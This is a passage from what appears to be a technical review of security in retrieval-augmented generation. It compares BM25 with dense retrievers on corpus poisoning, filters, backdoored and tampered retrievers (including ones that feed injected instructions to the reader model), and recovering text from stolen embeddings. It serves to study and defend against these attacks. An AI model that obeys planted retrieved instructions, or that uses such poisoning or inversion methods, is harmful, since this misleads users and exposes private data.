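The Wikipedia results are also less reassuring than they look. Thornton counts them as failed attacks because the planted documents appeared for nearly every harmless query too. An administrator would notice them more easily, but users would keep receiving them until then. The planted documents were about computer security, and a sample of 2,000 general articles probably had little else on the subject to compete with them.

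All of these samples are small. No successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the later tests had only 25 attempts each, built from five scenarios. The paper doesn't report how often the hybrid returned just one of the two planted documents. Dense retrieval alone returned at least one in 72% of cases, so the hybrid may sometimes have returned one too.

Thornton recommends giving the dense score a weight of no more than 0.5. The results do not clearly support this, because a weight of 0.7 also blocked all 50 of the simpler attacks. The attack on both parts succeeded least often at a weight of 0.7, in 20% of attempts on the stricter measure, compared with 44% at 0.3. That difference is six attempts out of 25 and could be due to chance.

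A hybrid gives no such protection when the attacker can repeat the question. In the stress test on SciFact, planted documents reached the top ten for every query with the hybrid of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, whether the attacker planted five documents or one.

Thornton did not measure how the hybrid affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Earlier comparisons suggest that a well-weighted hybrid often improves that accuracy, so a system that already uses one gets some protection from dense-only attacks without any change.

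### Splitting documents and reranking

Many poisoning studies test a simpler system than a company would use. They index each planted text whole and give the retriever's results directly to the reader. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added two common steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*: splitting documents into short passages and reranking the results. They used only dense retrievers, so their results do not show how BM25 would perform with the same steps.

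The table gives results with GPT-4o as the reader. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG success, retriever only | PoisonedRAG success, with splitting and reranking | Clean accuracy, retriever only | Clean accuracy, with splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88.2% | 13.3% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| HotpotQA | 87.6% | 16.7% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
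| MS MARCO | 85.3% | 15.3% | 60.0% | 57.9% |

The protection was large and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Nie and colleagues argue that splitting separates the part of the text that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the reader, and that rerankers give higher scores to passages that answer the question by themselves.

This explanation may be incomplete. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, the misleading part was only about 30 words long, so a planted text should often fit inside one of Nie and colleagues' larger passages, which had up to 512 characters. The misleading part also gave a direct answer, which a reranker should score highly. The table's comparison introduces splitting and reranking at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

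The protection also disappeared when the attacker optimised the attack for the whole system. This attack succeeded on 92.2% of Natural Questions queries with GPT-4o. Much of its success depended on having a similar reranker to optimise against, since the rate fell to 55.8% when the researchers left the reranker out of the attack's goal. TrustRAG, an existing defence that looks for suspicious groups of documents and conflicting claims, reduced the full attack's success rate only to 69.0%.

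### Filters and what they remove

Nonsense passages should be easy to filter out, because they are very hard for a language model to predict. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measured this as perplexity, using GPT-2. Perplexity was 143 for normal Natural Questions documents, 5,726 for documents optimised against ANCE and 989 for those optimised against Contriever, so a filter could catch both kinds of optimised document.

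The filter failed on more natural text. Documents that included the user's question had a perplexity of 119, and fluent paraphrases written to attract the retriever had 74, so both looked more normal than the genuine documents. Optimised text also escaped in one case, with a perplexity of 113 for the dense retriever Multilingual E5. Rewording documents before indexing them disrupted optimised nonsense but did little against text that stayed relevant to the question however it was worded.

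Another option is to reject documents that match the query too closely. Sung and colleagues removed any document that contained at least 95% of the query's terms, weighted by rarity. With their hybrid, this blocked every planted document that repeated the full question. On SciFact, nDCG@10 for ordinary searches fell only from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus, it fell by half, from 0.267 to 0.134, because a relevant document can easily contain every word of a two-word query.

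A stricter filter was worse. To stop most planted documents that used only four of the query's words, Sung and colleagues had to reject any document containing 40% of the query's terms. This cut the share of SciFact queries with a planted document to 5.3%, but nDCG@10 on ordinary searches fell to 0.082, which would make the system almost useless. They also tried reordering the results to make them more varied, which moved some relevant documents up but didn't keep out any planted ones.

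Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences for dense retrievers. RAGPart embeds pieces of each document separately, averages different combinations of them and favours documents that rank highly in many combinations, so a planted phrase in one piece has less influence. RAGMask hides short parts of each retrieved document and removes any that contribute a suspiciously large share of the document's similarity to the query. Both methods reduced the success of all four attacks tested. They slightly worsened results on ordinary searches, RAGMask less than RAGPart.

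These methods need more computing or storage. If RAGPart splits each document into five pieces and combines them three at a time, it stores ten vectors per document instead of one. For DPR's 21 million passages, the vectors would grow from about 65 to 646 gigabytes. RAGMask keeps the original index but has to embed many altered copies of the top documents for each query.

Neither method can stop a relevant document that is false, because a retriever measures only relevance. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which is a good match for a question about the capital of France. BM25 has the same problem, since the document contains both "capital" and "France".

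Planted documents can work even without added text to attract the retriever. When Zou and colleagues planted only the false statements, the reader gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the Natural Questions queries and all of the HotpotQA queries. Preventing this requires checks outside the retriever, such as restricting who can add documents or comparing claims with other sources.

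## Attacks on the trained model and the stored index

A dense retriever has two parts that BM25 lacks, a trained model and a store of vectors. An attacker who tampers with the model can control what certain questions retrieve, and one who steals the vectors can often recover much of the original text. BM25 has no trained model to tamper with, but a stolen BM25 index also reveals text because it contains the words themselves.

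### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or subject. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) adds one to a dense retriever through its fine-tuning data. In the paper's scenario, the victim accepts a document collection and a set of training pairs from the attacker. Some pairs are genuine, but others match questions on a chosen subject with one malicious document. Ordinary training then moves the vectors of such questions towards that document's vector. The document contains an instruction to the reader model, such as to add a link to its answer.

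The researchers chose Alzheimer's disease and nutrition as the subjects. For comparison, they also tried ordinary corpus poisoning, planting a few documents on the subject without tampering with the training. The table gives the percentage of questions on the subject for which a planted document ranked first or in the top ten.

| Subject | Collection | Corpus poisoning, top 1 | Backdoor, top 1 | Corpus poisoning, top 10 | Backdoor, top 10 |
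|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | NFCorpus | 63 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Alzheimer's | HotpotQA | 17 | 99 | 78 | 99 |
| Nutrition | NFCorpus | 14 | 97 | 37 | 97 |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA | 6 | 98 | 33 | 100 |

The backdoor worked almost every time, even for nutrition, a broad subject with no single keyword. Standard accuracy tests would not have revealed it. On NFCorpus, the share of ordinary queries with a relevant top result rose from 48% to 52% after clean fine-tuning and to 51% or 52% after poisoned fine-tuning. Inspecting the stored vectors would not have revealed it either, because the training changed only the question encoder.

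The effect on answers depended on the reader model. Llama-3-8B followed the planted instruction for at least 95% of questions in every backdoor test. Vicuna-7B followed it for only 17% of the Alzheimer's questions on NFCorpus when given ten documents. The attack also works only if the victim both trains on the attacker's data and indexes the attacker's document.

### Tampered models

Many organisations download a finished retriever, so an attacker can tamper with the model before they receive it. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a retriever that works normally unless a question contains a grammatical error, which triggers it to return planted passages. *TrojanRAG* (2024) considers an attacker who publishes a complete, backdoored retrieval system for others to download. Both attacks also require malicious text in the collection.

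Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, removed that requirement. They tampered with two dense retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and had an agent use them to search an unchanged collection. In one attack, the retriever learned to return an existing page about Pavia Cathedral in response to the trigger word "author". The table gives F1, which measures how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

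| Questions | Retriever | Original model | Tampered model, no trigger | Tampered model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 56.9 | 56.6 | 26.5 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 72.0 | 71.5 | 46.3 |

For at least 99.8% of questions with the trigger, every search returned the cathedral page in the top three results, even though the agent kept changing its queries. Without the trigger, the page appeared for less than 3% of questions. One irrelevant page in three would not normally halve the quality of an answer, so the tampering probably made the other results worse too.

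Xu and colleagues also trained retrievers to hide useful evidence or to prolong the search. The strongest version of the search-prolonging attack increased the number of searches by 78–88% and the time to answer by 80–126%. Tampering with the retriever alone doesn't let an attacker add false claims to the collection, so it is better suited to hiding evidence and wasting resources than to spreading a particular lie.

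Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After five passes through 27,500 clean examples, F1 on HotpotQA questions with the trigger was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before. The researchers also found ways to make a tampered model harder for software to detect.

Backdoors can also affect generated code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a tampered retriever selected the attacker's code up to 15 times as often as under simpler poisoning methods. The tampered retriever also nearly doubled the rate at which the language model wrote vulnerable code.

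BM25 has no equivalent weakness because it has no training step and only counts words in the user's own collection. An attacker could still alter the search software, but an engineer could detect a false score by calculating it by hand or with another BM25 program. Checking a dense model's weights independently requires a trusted copy of the same model.

### Recovering text from vectors

Companies sometimes send only vectors to an outside search service and keep the text themselves, but the text can often be recovered from the vectors. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) gave the first strong evidence of this. Earlier attempts had recovered little more than an unordered set of words.

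Vec2Text reconstructs text from a stolen vector by repeated correction. One model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the stolen vector, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to revise the guess. In one example, the first guess about a German glass artist had the wrong birth date and birthplace, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

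| Encoder | Text | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | Token overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 | 26.0% | 81 |

The attack's accuracy depends heavily on text length. Thirty-two tokens is about 24 words, and DPR's 100-word passages are longer than any text in the table. But an inexact copy can still expose private details. The attack recovered 89% of full names from the clinical notes, which contained invented names in place of the patients' real ones.

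The attacker needs access to the encoder. In one test, 50 rounds of correction recovered the exact text in 52.0% of cases when the model could embed each guess, and in 4.2% when it couldn't. This requirement offers little protection if the encoder is a public model or a commercial service that anyone can use.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of attack on two newer commercial embedders. They tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

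| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General prompts | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The health prompts may have been easier because many follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". They were not medical records, and the researchers didn't measure how often the attack recovered sensitive details.

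These lower rates don't show that embedders have become safer, because the rate for GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92% result, was only 9% on Wikipedia here. The texts and training data differed, and Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate text at a time. Morris and colleagues reached 92% with 50 rounds and several candidates, but about 40% with 20 rounds and one candidate.

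Adding random noise to the vectors is a simple defence. At one noise level, Morris and colleagues cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while lowering retrieval accuracy by about 2%. Ten times as much noise made the retriever almost useless. However, they had not trained their attack on noisy vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise first, so the earlier result is not good evidence that noise protects against an attacker who expects it.

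Some systems may be harder to attack. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion recovered no meaningful wording from a private language-model system that stored one noisy vector for every four tokens. That system was not a retriever, and the test can't show how much of the protection came from the noise.

### Attacks that need less access

Later attacks each relaxed a different condition. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes a method that never queries the victim's encoder but needs a leaked set of texts with their vectors. *ALGEN* (2025) reports success with only a few leaked samples, while earlier methods needed 100,000 to several million. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) removed the need to train a separate model for each encoder. Their method recovers the main meaning of a text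 but still must query the encoder.

Hiding the encoder's name may not help much. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, showed that an attacker with a copy of the collection can identify the encoder from the system's search results alone. The attacker sends the same queries to the system and to several known models, then rules out any model that returns different documents. The attack works only if the right model is among the candidates. Identifying the encoder also weakens the protection that a secret model gives against universal poisoning.

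Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further with vec2vec, which needs neither the victim's encoder nor any matching texts. Two models' vectors are not directly comparable, but their overall arrangement can be similar. vec2vec uses this similarity to translate stolen vectors into the space of a model the attacker does have. Its training has three main goals:

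- Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from the known model's own vectors.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Texts that were close together before translation should stay close afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations by checking whether each one was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. On Wikipedia text similar to the training data, 82–100% of translations passed, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, only 1–60% passed when the two models had different underlying architectures.

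They then applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to the translated vectors. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed information about as many as 80% of emails and 67% of tweets. Revealing some information is a much looser standard than exact recovery, and the email test had only 50 messages. One reconstruction of an email about an expense report mentioned an "upcoming expense statement", which reveals the subject but not the wording.

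The attack on medical records was even weaker. When the architectures differed, ten guesses included at least one correct disease description for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation.

vec2vec also needs many vectors. For one pair of models, the translation was correct for 92% of texts after training on a million vectors from the unknown model, 81% after 50,000 and 1% after 10,000. A small company's collection might therefore be safe from this version of the attack. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) proposes a simpler linear translation to avoid the heavy computation that the original requires.

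### What an inverted index reveals

BM25 is no more private, because a thief who copies its inverted index can collect every term listed for a given passage. In the earlier example, the thief would learn that passage 1 contains "cat", "fifteen", "live" and "year". Names, diagnoses and account numbers are just as readable. Collecting the terms requires no trained model or guessing, and it works equally well on long passages.

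Many search engines record word positions so that users can search for phrases. A thief who copies such an index can put most of the text back in order, though stemming will have removed some word endings. Basic BM25 doesn't need to store word positions.

Vectors are harder to read than an index of words, but people may protect them less carefully. Elaasar and Lopes describe a common assumption that embeddings are private by design. A company that deletes customers' messages but keeps the vectors may believe it no longer holds the contents, a mistake it is less likely to make with an index of words. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text. In many retrieval systems, the database also stores the passages for the reader model, so a thief who copies the whole database gets the text with either kind of index.

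### What a defender can inspect

An engineer investigating why a suspicious document ranks first under BM25 can see exactly how many points each word added to its score, as in the repair-manual example.

A dense score can't be broken down by word in this way. Each number in a passage's vector depends on all the passage's words together, so removing one word changes the effect of the others. For example, if removing "worn" from a passage lowers its score by 6 and removing "impeller" lowers it by 5, but removing both lowers it by 18, there is no single correct way to divide those 18 points between the two words.

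Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributes to a dense retriever's score. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) uses one that compares the text with a baseline of padding tokens, then sums each word's contribution over the top 25 documents. A different baseline could give different contributions. These estimates can suggest what to investigate, but they are less reliable than BM25's breakdown because there is no true value to check them against.

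A whole vector can also be translated into words. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, passed dense vectors through the language model's word-prediction layer, which SPLADE also uses to choose its terms, and got a ranked list of the words each vector seemed to represent. When a retriever handled rare names badly, parts of those names tended to be missing from the list. This is a useful clue to why the retriever fails, but it is only a correlation. The list also doesn't divide a score into exact contributions.

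Either method might expose a backdoor, for instance by showing that the word "author" has an odd influence on the ranking of a page about a cathedral. But an engineer would first have to suspect the query containing that word, and a tampered model behaves almost normally on other queries.

The table compares the main types of retriever. Its entries for learned sparse retrieval and late interaction are inferred from how those methods work, because the experiments above only attacked retrievers with one vector per text.

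| Retriever | Can an attacker tamper with a trained model? | What a stolen index reveals | How far an engineer can explain a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | The terms in every passage, in readable form | Exact points for each word |
| Dense, one vector per text | Yes | Often much of a short text, but less of a long one | Estimates only |
| Learned sparse (SPLADE) | Yes | Readable terms and weights, including some terms not in the text | Exact points for each term, but a neural network sets the weights |
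| Late interaction (ColBERT) | Yes | A vector for every token, which may reveal more than a single vector | Exact points for each query token, but a neural network determines the matches |
| Hybrid of BM25 and dense | Yes, in the dense part | Everything that either index reveals | Exact for BM25's part, estimates for the dense part |
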